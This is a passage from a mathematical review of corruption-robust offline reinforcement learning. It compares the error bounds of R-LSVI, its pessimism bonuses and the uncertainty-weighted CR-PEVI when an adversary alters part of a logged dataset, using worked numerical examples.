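A median is enough in the tabular case, but with general features one record gives information about several directions at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume a "robust least-squares oracle", a regression routine whose error bound they take as given. One of their examples is the method in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020), which removes records with suspicious features and then runs a classical robust regression on the rest.

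A dataset with one feature x and one response y shows why both stages are necessary. The true relation is y = 2x plus a little noise, and the last two records are false.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| y | −3.9 | −2.1 | −1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22 | 0 |

Least squares on all eight records gives a slope of 0.11. Record 8 dominates the fit because a record's influence grows with the square of x. The fitted line passes within 2.2 of record 8 but misses the genuine record 6 by 3.9, so a rule that drops the two records with the largest errors would drop records 7 and 6 and keep record 8. Refitting would then give a slope of about 0.04, even further from the true value.

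The filter uses only x. Suppose the analyst knows that x² averages about 2 in clean data. In this log it averages 52, so something is wrong. The filter removes records at random, with higher probabilities for outliers. If the probability is proportional to x², record 8 has a 97% chance of being removed first. Removing it lowers the average of x² to 1.9, and the filter stops. With many features, the filter repeats this along whichever direction has the largest spread.

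The first stage keeps record 7 because its x is ordinary. Least squares on the remaining seven records gives a slope of 3.54, so the second stage must correct for record 7's false response. Pensia and colleagues analyze three classical estimators for this stage, including least trimmed squares, which minimizes the squared errors after leaving out the m worst records. An alternating procedure computes it by repeatedly fitting a line and subtracting the m largest errors from the corresponding responses. With m = 1, record 7 has the largest error each time, and the slope goes from 3.54 to 2.12, then to 2.01, and settles at 2.00, the slope of the six genuine records.

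Another of the three estimators uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of any single error. With a threshold of 1 it gives a slope of 2.08, and the result would be the same if record 7 read 22 million instead of 22. Pensia and colleagues prove the better error bounds for this estimator.

Neither stage can remove a false record that looks ordinary, such as x = 1 and y = 1.8. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) notes that an error of order ε times the noise level is unavoidable even with unlimited data.

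### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Zhang and colleagues assume that the clean features x come independently from the data distribution ν and have length at most 1. Each clean target is xᵀw* plus noise, with mean zero, variance γ² and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. After an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of N such samples, the oracle returns an estimate ŵ with two properties, each with high probability. The first concerns the parameters and requires uniform coverage at level ξ:

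$$\|\hat w-w^*\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2N}}+\frac{\gamma}{\xi}\,\varepsilon.$$

The second concerns the predictions and requires no coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(x^\top(\hat w-w^*))^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{N}+\gamma^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound on the parameters limits the prediction error for every action, including rare ones, because no feature vector is longer than 1. The bound on the predictions limits only the average squared error over the log, so the error on a rare action can still be large. Because this bound is on the squared error, the typical error is of order √ε. R-LSVI under uniform coverage uses only the bound on the parameters.

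In R-LSVI, the noise γ comes from the random reward, which has standard deviation σ, and the random next state. Estimated values lie between 0 and H, so their standard deviation is at most H/2. Zhang and colleagues obtain γ ≤ σ + H/2 and round it up to σ + H.

Plain least squares satisfies the first guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues accept it in that case. A false record then has a feature vector of length at most 1 and a target that is wrong by at most H. If a fraction ε of the records are false, they shift the regression equations by at most εH. Solving the equations divides this shift by roughly ξ, as long as ε is much smaller than ξ, so the error is about Hε/ξ, which has the required form. A special oracle is therefore needed only when rewards can be arbitrarily large, like the clerk's 100.

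The match is looser for unbounded rewards. Pensia and colleagues assume features with mean zero, a known covariance and moderate fourth moments, and noise that is independent of the features. The workshop violates the independence condition, because the next state is random after running a good machine and certain after a service. The fourth-moment condition is a problem in any large table. With 50 equally frequent state-action pairs, an indicator feature scaled to have mean square 1 is 0 in 98% of the records and about 7 in the rest. Its fourth moment is 50, compared with 3 for a standard normal variable. Few genuine records describe each pair, so a filter has trouble distinguishing them from outliers. With bounded fourth moments alone, the error of their method grows as ε^(3/4), or as √ε if the covariance is unknown. The error comes close to order ε if the covariance is known and the features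 have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (2018) gives examples in which no method achieves a useful guarantee without conditions on the feature distribution. The oracle of Zhang and colleagues cannot work for an arbitrary w*, because an adversary who replaces every record in one direction can make the weight in that direction impossible to recover, however large it is. In R-LSVI, true values never exceed H, which limits the resulting error.

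Running time is a further constraint. For normally distributed features with unknown covariance, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) reports that an exponential-time method reaches the optimal error of order σε with about d/ε² samples. A polynomial-time method comes within a factor log(1/ε) of that error with about d²/ε² samples. For d = 50 and ε = 0.0001, with constants set to 1, the exponential-time method needs 5 billion samples and the polynomial-time method needs 250 billion.

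### From one regression to the whole horizon

With the first guarantee, Zhang and colleagues prove that under uniform coverage R-LSVI satisfies, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^2H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2N}}+\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term vanishes as the log grows. The second stays, however large N is.

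The proof rests on the rule that Bellman errors add up over the horizon. Let eₕ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between Q̂ₕ and the value that the true Bellman operator would assign given V̂ₕ₊₁. The algorithm overvalues its own policy by at most e₁ + … + e_H, since each step contributes one error, and it undervalues the best policy by at most the same sum. It chose its own policy because the estimate was at least as high, so

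$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h\;\le\;2H\max_h e_h,\qquad e_h\le\|\hat w_h-w_h^*\|.$$

Here w*ₕ is the weight vector that the true Bellman operator would produce. Inserting the oracle's bound with N/H records and γ = σ + H gives the theorem's first term up to a constant. The second term is (σ + H)Hε/ξ, which is smaller than the theorem's by a factor of H.

The extra factor probably comes from splitting the data into H parts, which Zhang and colleagues say adds a factor of H. In the worst case, all εN false records land in one part and make up a fraction Hε of it. But the split is random and happens after the corruption, so each part of a large log contains a fraction close to ε. Even in the worst case, if one adds the errors of the regressions instead of multiplying the largest by H, the total is the same as with a fraction ε in every part, provided that Hε stays well below ξ.

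### Unknown ε, and an empty bound

None of the four steps uses ε or ξ. Every direction has enough genuine records to outweigh the false ones, so the algorithm needs no penalty, and therefore no estimate of the corruption to set the penalty's size. The oracle may still need ε, as the filter of Pensia and colleagues does. An upper limit on ε is enough for their filter, but the guaranteed error then depends on that limit instead of the true level.

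Uniform coverage can outweigh the false records only while ε is smaller than ξ. About a fraction ξ of the data lies along the weakest direction of feature space, so an adversary who can corrupt a larger fraction can replace all of it. In the workshop, where ξ is 0.02, the adversary only needs to forge the records of the 20 services of a worn machine.

The bound stops being informative well before this point, because returns cannot exceed H. For H = 10, σ = 1 and ξ = 1/50, with constants set to 1, it exceeds 10 once ε passes 0.00018, or about two records in ten thousand. The version with one factor of H less stays below 10 until ε reaches about 0.0018, roughly a tenth of ξ.

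### A gap of 110

Take the same values with d = 50 features, so that ξ = 1/d is the best possible coverage, and let the adversary alter one record in ten thousand, ε = 0.0001. With constants set to 1, the two bounds are:

| | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for R-LSVI | (σ + H)H²ε/ξ | 11 × 100 × 0.0001 × 50 = 5.5 |
| Lower bound for every algorithm | dHε | 50 × 10 × 0.0001 = 0.05 |

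The highest possible expected return is 10, so under the theorem R-LSVI could lose more than half of it, while the lower bound rules out only losses below half a per cent. The theorem's corruption term is (σ + H)H = 110 times the lower bound. Its sampling term is even larger for a dataset of ordinary size. If poly(d) is d, as for least squares with bounded rewards, the sampling term falls to 5.5, the size of the corruption term, only at about 500 million records.

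Zhang and colleagues call the remaining error "unimprovable", though the published version limits this claim to their own algorithm. The theorem does not establish even this narrower claim, because an upper bound cannot show that a loss must occur. Zhang and colleagues list the dependence on H among the open problems.

One factor of H in the ratio comes from counting the split loosely. Without it, the upper bound is 0.55 and the ratio is σ + H = 11. The remaining factor comes from the targets. An altered next state can change a target by up to H, but the adversary in the lower bound alters only rewards, which changes the mean by at most 1 per altered record.

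An adversary who alters next states can do more damage than that lower bound accounts for. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day for ten days unless it breaks down, after which it earns nothing. The operator can choose between two settings, and each accounts for a fiftieth of the log. The adversary can alter 0.5% of the records for the first setting, just enough to hide a daily breakdown risk of a little under 0.5%. The second setting has a risk of 0.25%. The corrupted log looks the same as a clean log from a machine that never breaks down on the first setting. Choosing the first setting loses about 0.11 if the log is corrupted, and choosing the second loses about 0.11 if it is clean. If the adversary altered the same number of rewards instead, the wrong choice would lose only about 0.025. A breakdown forfeits all later rewards, so the loss grows as dH²ε while dHε is small. If σ is no larger than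 H, this has the same order as the tightened upper bound for R-LSVI, which suggests that the gap in H comes from the two proofs and that the algorithm is close to the best achievable.

### Later results on the horizon

Later papers do not settle the question in these terms. Tran and colleagues still list Zhang and colleagues' result with a factor of H³, and the bound that Tran and colleagues prove for sparse problems also contains H³. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies a method that learns the transition probabilities and then plans with them. Under uniform coverage, the method's corruption term is larger than the corresponding lower bound by a factor of H.

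Ye and colleagues come closest. For linear MDPs with good coverage, their corruption term is of order dζ/n, which matches their lower bound, but their algorithm needs to know ζ. In the case above, the adversary alters 0.001 records per episode and returns reach 10. If it alters only rewards, dζ/n is 0.05, the same as the lower bound in the table. Altering a next state can have ten times the effect, which raises the term to 0.5, close to the tightened R-LSVI bound of 0.55.

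## Pessimism when the data cover only some policies

Without a bonus, R-LSVI has a guarantee only under uniform coverage. With a pessimism bonus, it has a guarantee for any policy that the data cover. For example, if the workshop log never shows a worn machine being serviced, the guarantee still holds for the policy of always running the machine. Zhang and colleagues derive a bonus that remains large enough when an adversary has altered part of the log.

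### Twice the bonus along one path

The argument for clean data comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They ask how far each estimate Q̂ falls short of the value that the true Bellman operator 𝔹 would assign, given the estimated values of the next step:

$$\iota_h(s,a)=(\mathbb{B}\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

A positive ι means that the estimate is too low. The suboptimality of the learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π̃ is then exactly

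$$-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\hat Q_h(s,\tilde\pi)-\hat Q_h(s,\hat\pi)\big].$$

The last sum is never positive, because π̂ takes the action with the highest estimate. The first sum covers the states and actions that the learned policy visits, and it is harmful if estimates there are too high. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, in which the learner picks an action that happened to earn a lot in the log but is unrelated to the best policy. They call the middle sum intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no algorithm can eliminate it.

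Now suppose that the regression estimate is within Γ of the true value at every state, action and step, and that the algorithm subtracts Γ from it. The lowered estimate is never too high, and it is too low by at most 2Γ. The first sum then cannot be harmful, and only the middle one remains:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s,a)\big].$$

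Suppose up to ten of the workshop's 1,000 records are false and each can move a regression target by at most 1. Together they shift the mean of a cell with n records by at most 10/n, so 10/n is a valid bonus if we ignore sampling noise and the split of the log by day.

| State and action | Records | Bonus | Visits by the best policy | Visits by always running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 550 | 0.018 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
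| good, service | 80 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| worn, run | 350 | 0.029 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| worn, service | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Visits are expected counts over the two days. The best policy earns 0.80, and twice its summed bonus is 0.27, so the learned policy earns at least 0.53. Always running the machine earns 0.76, and twice its summed bonus is 0.09, which raises the guarantee to 0.67. If the log is clean, the algorithm with these bonuses learns to run the machine every day and earns 0.76.

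The bound includes only the bonuses along the comparison policy's path, but the bonus must exceed the error everywhere. This is because, as Tran and colleagues explain, value iteration chooses its policy after fixing the estimates, so the policy tends to go wherever an estimate is too high. Actor-critic methods can avoid this requirement because they fix a policy before evaluating it. Pessimism also has a drawback on clean data, since the learned policy avoids poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high" (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

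### From an average error to a penalty for each action

The bonus of Jin and colleagues accounts only for sampling noise. Their proofs hold however the data collector chooses actions, even adversarially, but they assume that every reward and next state comes from the true process, so a false reward violates their assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues instead start from the regression oracle's guarantee on predictions, which needs no coverage. With a long log and reward noise no larger than H, this guarantee bounds the average squared error by about H²ε. A cell with a share ν of the records contributes ν times its own squared error to this average, so its error is at most about H√(ε/ν).

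In a linear MDP the same step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a positive definite matrix Λ, write ‖φ‖ in the inverse-covariance norm as

$$\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

This number is large when few records inform the direction φ, and on a table it equals 1/√ν if Λ is the covariance matrix. The prediction error at φ is at most the weight error, measured in the norm of Λ, times ‖φ‖ in the inverse norm. The true covariance matrix is unknown, and the log's own version may include forged feature vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore use

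$$\Lambda_h=\frac35\Big(\frac HN\sum_{i=1}^{N/H}\phi_i\phi_i^\top+(\varepsilon+\lambda)I\Big),\qquad \lambda=c'\,\frac{dH\log(N/\delta)}{N},$$

where I is the identity matrix, c′ a constant and δ the allowed probability of failure. The sum runs over the records for step h. The factor 3/5 and the λ term allow for chance differences between the log and the data-collecting distribution.

The ε term corrects for both forged and removed records. A fraction ε of forged vectors, each no longer than 1, can add at most ε to the apparent coverage of any direction. For example, an adversary with ε = 0.02 can forge 20 services of a worn machine in a log that has none. The apparent share is then 0.02, and the entry of Λ for this cell, leaving out the factor 3/5 and λ, is 0.02 + ε = 0.04. The proof compares this with the true share plus 2ε, which is also 0.04, so the forgeries cannot make the bonus too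 small. If the adversary removes genuine records, the ε term makes up for the lost coverage and keeps the bonus from growing too large.

Apart from terms that do not depend on ε, Zhang and colleagues summarize the resulting bonus as

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)\approx H\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}.$$

This summary omits a factor that matters for large d. In the theorem, the coefficient of √ε is (σ + H) + 2H√d, up to a constant. The 2H√d comes from the ε term in Λ, which adds ε times the squared length of the weight error, and the true weights can have length H√d. With d = 50, H = 10 and σ = 1, 2H√d is about 141 and σ + H is 11.

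### What the theorem guarantees

The bound for partial coverage, Theorem 3.3 of Zhang and colleagues, applies to any comparison policy with a finite relative condition number κ. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, R-LSVI with this bonus satisfies

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{(\sigma+H)\sqrt{H^3\kappa}\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\sqrt N}+\big((\sigma+H)H+H^2\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}.$$

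The factor √(dκ) comes from averaging the norm ‖φ‖ along the comparison policy's path. The average of 1/√ν is at most the square root of the average of 1/ν, and on a table the average of 1/ν is at most dκ. For the best workshop policy, the average of 1/ν is 6.8, below the bound of dκ = 4 × 5 = 20. In a linear MDP, the same argument uses the trace of the covariance matrix, and the factor grows to √(5dκ).

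The algorithm does not use κ or the comparison policy. After a single run, the bound holds for every covered policy, but it is looser for policies that the log covers less well. Jin and colleagues compare only with the optimal policy.

The corruption term is large, though. With d = 50, H = 10 and σ = 1 as before, κ = 5 and one false record in ten thousand, it is 817 × √0.025, or about 129 with constants set to 1, while returns cannot exceed 10. Even with κ = 1, the smallest value possible in the tabular case, the term falls below 10 only when fewer than three records in a million are false. Tran and colleagues list the term as H²√(dκε), without the extra √d, which holds if the length of the weight vector does not grow with d.

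### An older bonus without the square root

Work on online learning had already produced a different bonus. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, study learners that must explore while an adversary takes over some of the episodes. For linear MDPs, the corruption part of their bonus has the form

$$H\varepsilon\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-2}\phi}.$$

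Up to a factor of 2, the formula follows from the same argument as the bound for plain least squares under uniform coverage, except that solving the equations now multiplies the shift, of length at most 2Hε, by Λ⁻¹ instead of dividing it by ξ. In the tabular case, the older bonus is Hε/ν and the newer one is H√(ε/ν). For ε = 0.01, they compare as follows.

| Share of the log ν | Older bonus | Newer bonus |
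|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04H | 0.2H |
| 0.01 | H | H |
| 0.001 | 10H | 3.2H |

The two bonuses are equal at ν = ε, and the newer one is smaller only when ν < ε. But estimated values lie between 0 and H, so a bonus of H or more sets the estimate to 0. Both bonuses are that large at ν = 0.001, so on a table the newer one never preserves more of an estimate than the older one. In the workshop with ten false records, both bonuses lead to running the machine every day, but the newer one guarantees a return of only 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the older one.

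Zhang and colleagues introduce the newer bonus for linear MDPs with poor coverage and compare it with the older one in a simulation with three features, a million samples, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. The features come from a truncated normal distribution whose covariance matrix has two eigenvalues fixed at 1 and a third that shrinks towards 0. The benchmark is the largest shift in an estimate that an adversary can cause by changing 1% of the targets by at most 2H each, without changing the features.

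With good coverage, the older bonus is slightly above this benchmark and the newer one is well above it. This matches the formulas, under which the two bonuses differ by a factor of 1/√ε = 10 when Λ is the identity. As the third eigenvalue shrinks, the older bonus grows rapidly, while the newer bonus and the benchmark stay bounded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither bonus is tight.

The growth of the older bonus depends partly on how the simulation regularizes Λ. It sets λ = 1 for the sum over a million samples, which is one millionth per sample, and the older bonus levels off only at HNε/λ = 10,000. The matrix in Theorem 3.3 includes ε = 0.01 per sample, ten thousand times as much. Every eigenvalue of that matrix is at least 0.6ε, and it follows that

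$$H\varepsilon\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-2}\phi}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.6}}\,H\sqrt{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

With the theorem's Λ, the older bonus is at most 1.3 times the newer one for every feature vector, and much smaller where coverage is good. The older bonus still needs an added term for the error from stronger regularization, which can increase it by a factor of about √d, but the full form of the newer bonus includes the same factor. The older bonus also assumes that false targets stay within a fixed range, whereas the newer one relies on an oracle that tolerates targets of any size.

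The newer bonus may also help online learners. Zhang and colleagues say that the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues tolerates a corrupted fraction of order T^(−3/4) in linear MDPs, where T is the amount of interaction, and that using the newer bonus instead raises this to T^(−1/2). Ignoring constant factors, when T is a million the tolerated fraction rises from about 30 to about 1,000 per million.

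### Is the square root necessary?

The lower bound, which holds for every algorithm, grows in proportion to ε, while the upper bound under partial coverage grows with √ε. If corruption falls by a factor of 100, the lower bound falls by the same factor, but the upper bound falls only by a factor of 10. Zhang and colleagues do not close this gap and expect that doing so requires a new, tighter bonus.

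In the tabular case with rewards between 0 and 1, the older bonus is enough. Corruption adds an error of at most about Hε/ν to an ordinary cell mean. The average of this error along the comparison policy's path is at most Hdκε, because the average of 1/ν is at most dκ. Summing over the horizon gives a loss of order H²dκε, which is linear in ε. In the example with a corruption term of 129, this loss is 2.5 with constants set to 1, which is Hκ = 50 times the lower bound of 0.05.

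The square root in Theorem 3.3 therefore arises because the proof goes through an average error. The oracle's bound on that average is tight in the worst case. If an adversary overwrites a cell that holds exactly an ε share of the log, the error there can reach H, and the average squared error is H²ε. But the adversary can use its budget only once, while the newer bonus is set as if every cell, even one with a quarter of the log, had suffered a concentrated attack of that size.

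General features make the problem harder. Suppose every genuine feature vector has a component of 0.1 or −0.1 in some direction, and the adversary replaces 1% of the records with vectors whose component is 1 and whose targets are wrong by H. Because the forged components are ten times as large, the least-squares weight in that direction is off by about H/2. The estimated value of a typical action is then off by 0.05H, which is five times Hε and half of H√ε. Filtering out records with unusual features would limit this damage, but only under further assumptions about the genuine records.

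In a related problem, an error of order √ε is unavoidable. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two problems with one state and one action whose true values differ by order √ε, yet an adversary under Huber's mixture model can give their observed rewards the same distribution. This is possible only if genuine rewards occasionally reach order 1/√ε, for example 10 when ε = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues assume light-tailed rewards with a fixed noise level σ, so this result does not explain the gap in their bounds.

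### A dispute about the regression rate

The sampling term in Theorem 3.3 relies on the oracle's average squared error falling as 1/N. Tran and colleagues object that the constant in this rate grows in inverse proportion to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Under partial coverage this eigenvalue can be 0, which would make the constant infinite in the case for which Zhang and colleagues wrote the theorem. Tran and colleagues argue that the best possible rate without such a constant is 1/√N. Their objection does not affect the corruption term.

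The clean-data results of Zhang and colleagues contradict the objection when d is fixed. For ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, they prove

$$|\text{error at }(s,a)|\;\le\;H\Big(\sqrt{d\lambda}+\sqrt{\tfrac{Hd\log(N/\delta\lambda)}{N}}\Big)\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}.$$

With λ of order dH/N up to logarithms, the squared bracket falls as 1/N and does not depend on a smallest eigenvalue. Ridge regression may get the weight in an unrecorded direction completely wrong, but the true weights have length at most H√d, and the squared norm defined by Λ multiplies the squared error in that direction by only λ.

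The rate does depend on d, which gives the objection force. With a million records and 50 features, d/N is 0.00005, far below 1/√N = 0.001. With two million features, d/N is 2 and a bound proportional to it is uninformative, while a 1/√N bound that depends on d only through a logarithm is still informative. Tran and colleagues study problems with more features than records, so the slower rate is the relevant one.

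For corrupted data, Zhang and colleagues assume the rate rather than prove it. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, ridge regression with the ε term in Λ is again enough. False records shift the equations by a vector whose length is of order Hε. Since Λ has no eigenvalue below 0.6ε, this shift causes a weight error of order Hε/√ε = H√ε in the norm of Λ. The regularization adds at most order H√(dε). Together, these two errors match the corruption part of the bonus in Theorem 3.3, without a special oracle or a condition on the smallest eigenvalue. For unbounded rewards, the theorem still depends on an oracle that achieves the assumed rate without coverage.

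### When the assumed ε is wrong

The bonus contains the corruption level ε, and the lower bound for learners who do not know ε implies that no version of the bonus can work without it. Zhang and colleagues require the true value of ε or a tight upper bound on it.

If a user overestimates ε, the guarantee still holds, but its bound depends on the assumed level of corruption. Assuming four times the true level doubles the corruption term in Theorem 3.3 and quadruples it with the older bonus. Lykouris and colleagues describe the same problem in online learning, where a simple method that takes an upper limit on the number of corrupted episodes has regret that grows with this limit, even if few episodes are corrupted.

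If the assumed level of corruption is high enough, the policy becomes arbitrary. In the workshop, running a worn machine earns 0.2 on the last day and accounts for 35% of the records. The newer bonus exceeds 0.2 once the user assumes more than 14 false records in 1,000, and the older bonus exceeds it once the user assumes more than 70. Both actions for a worn machine then have an estimate of 0, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

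Underestimating ε is more dangerous, because the first sum in the decomposition can become harmful again. That sum depends on where the learned policy goes, and κ describes only where the comparison policy goes. Suppose the user assumes two false records, but the adversary has changed ten of the 20 profits for servicing a worn machine from 0.1 to 1. The logged mean is then 0.55. The older bonus is 2/20 = 0.1, so the estimate is 0.45, higher than the 0.19 for running the machine. The learned policy therefore services worn machines on the last day and earns 0.1 instead of 0.2. The correct bonus of 0.5 would lower the estimate to 0.05, and the policy would run them.

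The newer bonus is looser, so it tolerates larger underestimates of the corruption level in well-covered cells. On a table with true level ε, it still exceeds the largest possible error in a cell if the assumed level is at least ε²/ν. For ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.25, that threshold is 0.0004, so the user could assume 25 times too little corruption and the bonus would still cover the error in that cell. The margin shrinks with ν and disappears at ν = ε, so it gives no protection for the rare actions that an adversary is most likely to attack.

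## Down-weighting uncertain samples

Uncertainty weighting limits how far false records shift the regression, whereas a pessimism bonus compensates for the shift afterward. The method divides each record's squared error by a number that grows when few other records inform the same direction of feature space. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of weight for linear contextual bandits, one-step problems in which the learner picks from a set of feature vectors that changes every round. Ye and colleagues adapted it to fixed logs, where it can make the loss from corruption proportional to ζ instead of √ζ.

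### How corruption widens the confidence radius

Consider a one-step problem with n records. Record i has a state-action pair z_i and the target

$$y_i=\bar f(z_i)+\zeta_i+e_i,$$

where f̄ is the true value function, ζ_i the alteration and e_i noise with mean zero. The absolute alterations add up to ζ. Least squares picks the function f̂ with the smallest squared error from a class F of functions with values between 0 and 1. Since f̂ fits the log at least as well as f̄ does, expanding the squares gives

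$$\sum_i\big(\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i)\big)^2\;\le\;2\sum_i\big(\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i)\big)e_i+2\sum_i\big(\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i)\big)\zeta_i.$$

The noise sum contributes a term of order ln N. In this section N is the covering number of F, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F closely, not the number of records. Each difference in the corruption sum is at most 1, so the sum contributes at most 2ζ. The square root of the left side is the confidence radius, which measures how far the fitted function can be from the true one over the whole log. It is of order √(ζ + ln N), and the bonus is proportional to it.

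The figure 2ζ assumes that f̂ is wrong by a full unit at every altered record. This can happen at an isolated record, but hardly at one with a hundred near-duplicates, because they hold the fit in place. Weighted regression therefore minimizes the sum of (f(z_i) − y_i)²/σ_i², with

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\Big(1,\frac{U_i}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad U_i=\sup_{f,f'\in F}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}.$$

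The uncertainty U_i is large if two functions in the class can disagree strongly at z_i while nearly agreeing on the rest of the log. For linear functions, it is at most the Λ⁻¹-weighted norm of φ(z_i), where Λ = λI + Σφφᵀ/σ². Ye and colleagues interpret the inverse square of this norm as the effective number of records in the direction of φ(z_i). The user chooses the constants α and λ.

Let L be the weighted version of the left side above. By the definition of U_i, f̂ and f̄ differ at z_i by at most U_i√(λ + L), and the weights keep U_i/σ_i² at or below α. The corruption sum is then at most of order αζ√(λ + L), and solving the inequality for L gives a radius of order αζ + √(ln N). With ln N = 10 and ζ = 1,000, the unweighted radius is about 32. Weighting with α = √(ln N)/ζ ≈ 0.003 reduces it to 6.3, compared with 3.2 on clean data. However, a smaller α reduces the weight of more records,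 which raises the uncertainty of the estimates that depend on them.

### One isolated record

Suppose a log has 101 records with a single feature x. A hundred of them have x = 0.1 and one has x = 1. The true reward is 0.2x, but someone has changed the reward of the record with x = 1 from 0.2 to 1. For simplicity, there is no noise and λ is 0.

The isolated record accounts for half of the sum of x², so ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.6, three times the true slope. With α = 0.1, the weights change as follows.

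| Round | Uncertainty, isolated record | σ², isolated record | Uncertainty, other records | σ², other records | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | – | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.28 |

The calculation takes several iterations because each weight depends on all the others. The online learner of He and colleagues avoids this by computing each round's weight from earlier rounds only. Ye and colleagues start with every σ² at 1 and recompute all of them until none more than doubles in an iteration, which here happens in the second. The procedure always stops, because the values never decrease and never exceed 1/(α√λ) when λ is positive. The resulting weights are within a factor of 2 of the exact solution, which is enough for the proof.

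Without weights, adding 0.8 to the reward in the isolated record shifts the slope by 0.4, while adding it to any other reward shifts the slope by 0.04. With weights, the shifts are 0.077 and 0.072, so an adversary gains almost nothing by attacking the isolated record instead of another. If the isolated record is genuine, the weights waste information, and with equal noise in every record they raise the standard error of the slope by 29%.

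The weights depend only on the features, so a false record and a genuine one with the same x get the same weight. The weights also don't limit the effect of a single very large reward. If one of the ordinary records had a reward of 1,000, the weighted slope would still be off by about 90.

### CR-PEVI, line by line

Ye and colleagues combine these weights with the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues and call the result Corruption-Robust Pessimistic Value Iteration (CR-PEVI). For linear functions it works as follows:

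1. Set the value after the last step to zero.
2. Go backwards from the last step. At step h, run the weight iteration on the n feature vectors in the log for that step.
3. Give each record the target r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), and find the weight vector ŵ that minimizes the weighted squared error.
4. Set the radius βₕ to a constant times αζₕ + √(ln N), where ζₕ is the corruption at step h and the logarithm also includes H and the allowed probability of failure.
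5. Compute the bonus b(s, a) = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with the weights included in Λ.
6. Subtract βₕb from the estimate φᵀŵ, replace negative results by 0, and let the policy take the action with the highest value.

Consider a one-step tabular problem, a cell with m records and α = √(ln N)/ζ. If m is below 1/α², the equation for the weights gives σ² = 1/(α²m), so the bonus is 1/(αm) and the penalty is about ζ/m. This is the adversary's budget divided by the number of records, as in the older bonus of Lykouris and colleagues. In a cell with more records, all weights are 1 and the penalty is the usual sampling error, of order √(ln N/m). Without weights, the penalty would be about √(ζ/m). Suppose the workshop log were a hundred times longer and ζ were 1,000. If constants are 1 and ln N is 10, the 35,000 records of running a worn machine would get a penalty of 0.17 without weights and 0.03 with them.

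For general functions, step 3 searches the whole class Fₕ. Step 4 forms a confidence set of every function whose weighted squared distance from the fit, plus λ, is at most βₕ². The bonus in step 5 is the largest disagreement at (s, a) between two functions in this set, relative to their disagreement on the logged data.

This version needs more assumptions. The class must be Bellman complete, meaning it contains the result of applying the Bellman operator to any function with values between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues also assume that the set of possible bonus functions has a bounded covering number. They concede that practical algorithms seldom use this bonus because it is unstable. CR-PEVI does not split the data by step, so its proof needs a covering argument, which makes ln N of order d² in the linear case.

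### What Theorem 1 requires

Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues assumes that the user knows ζ and sets α = H√(ln N)/ζ. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the suboptimality against the optimal policy is then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{CC}^\sigma\ln N}{n}}+\frac{\zeta\,\mathrm{CC}^\sigma}{n}.$$

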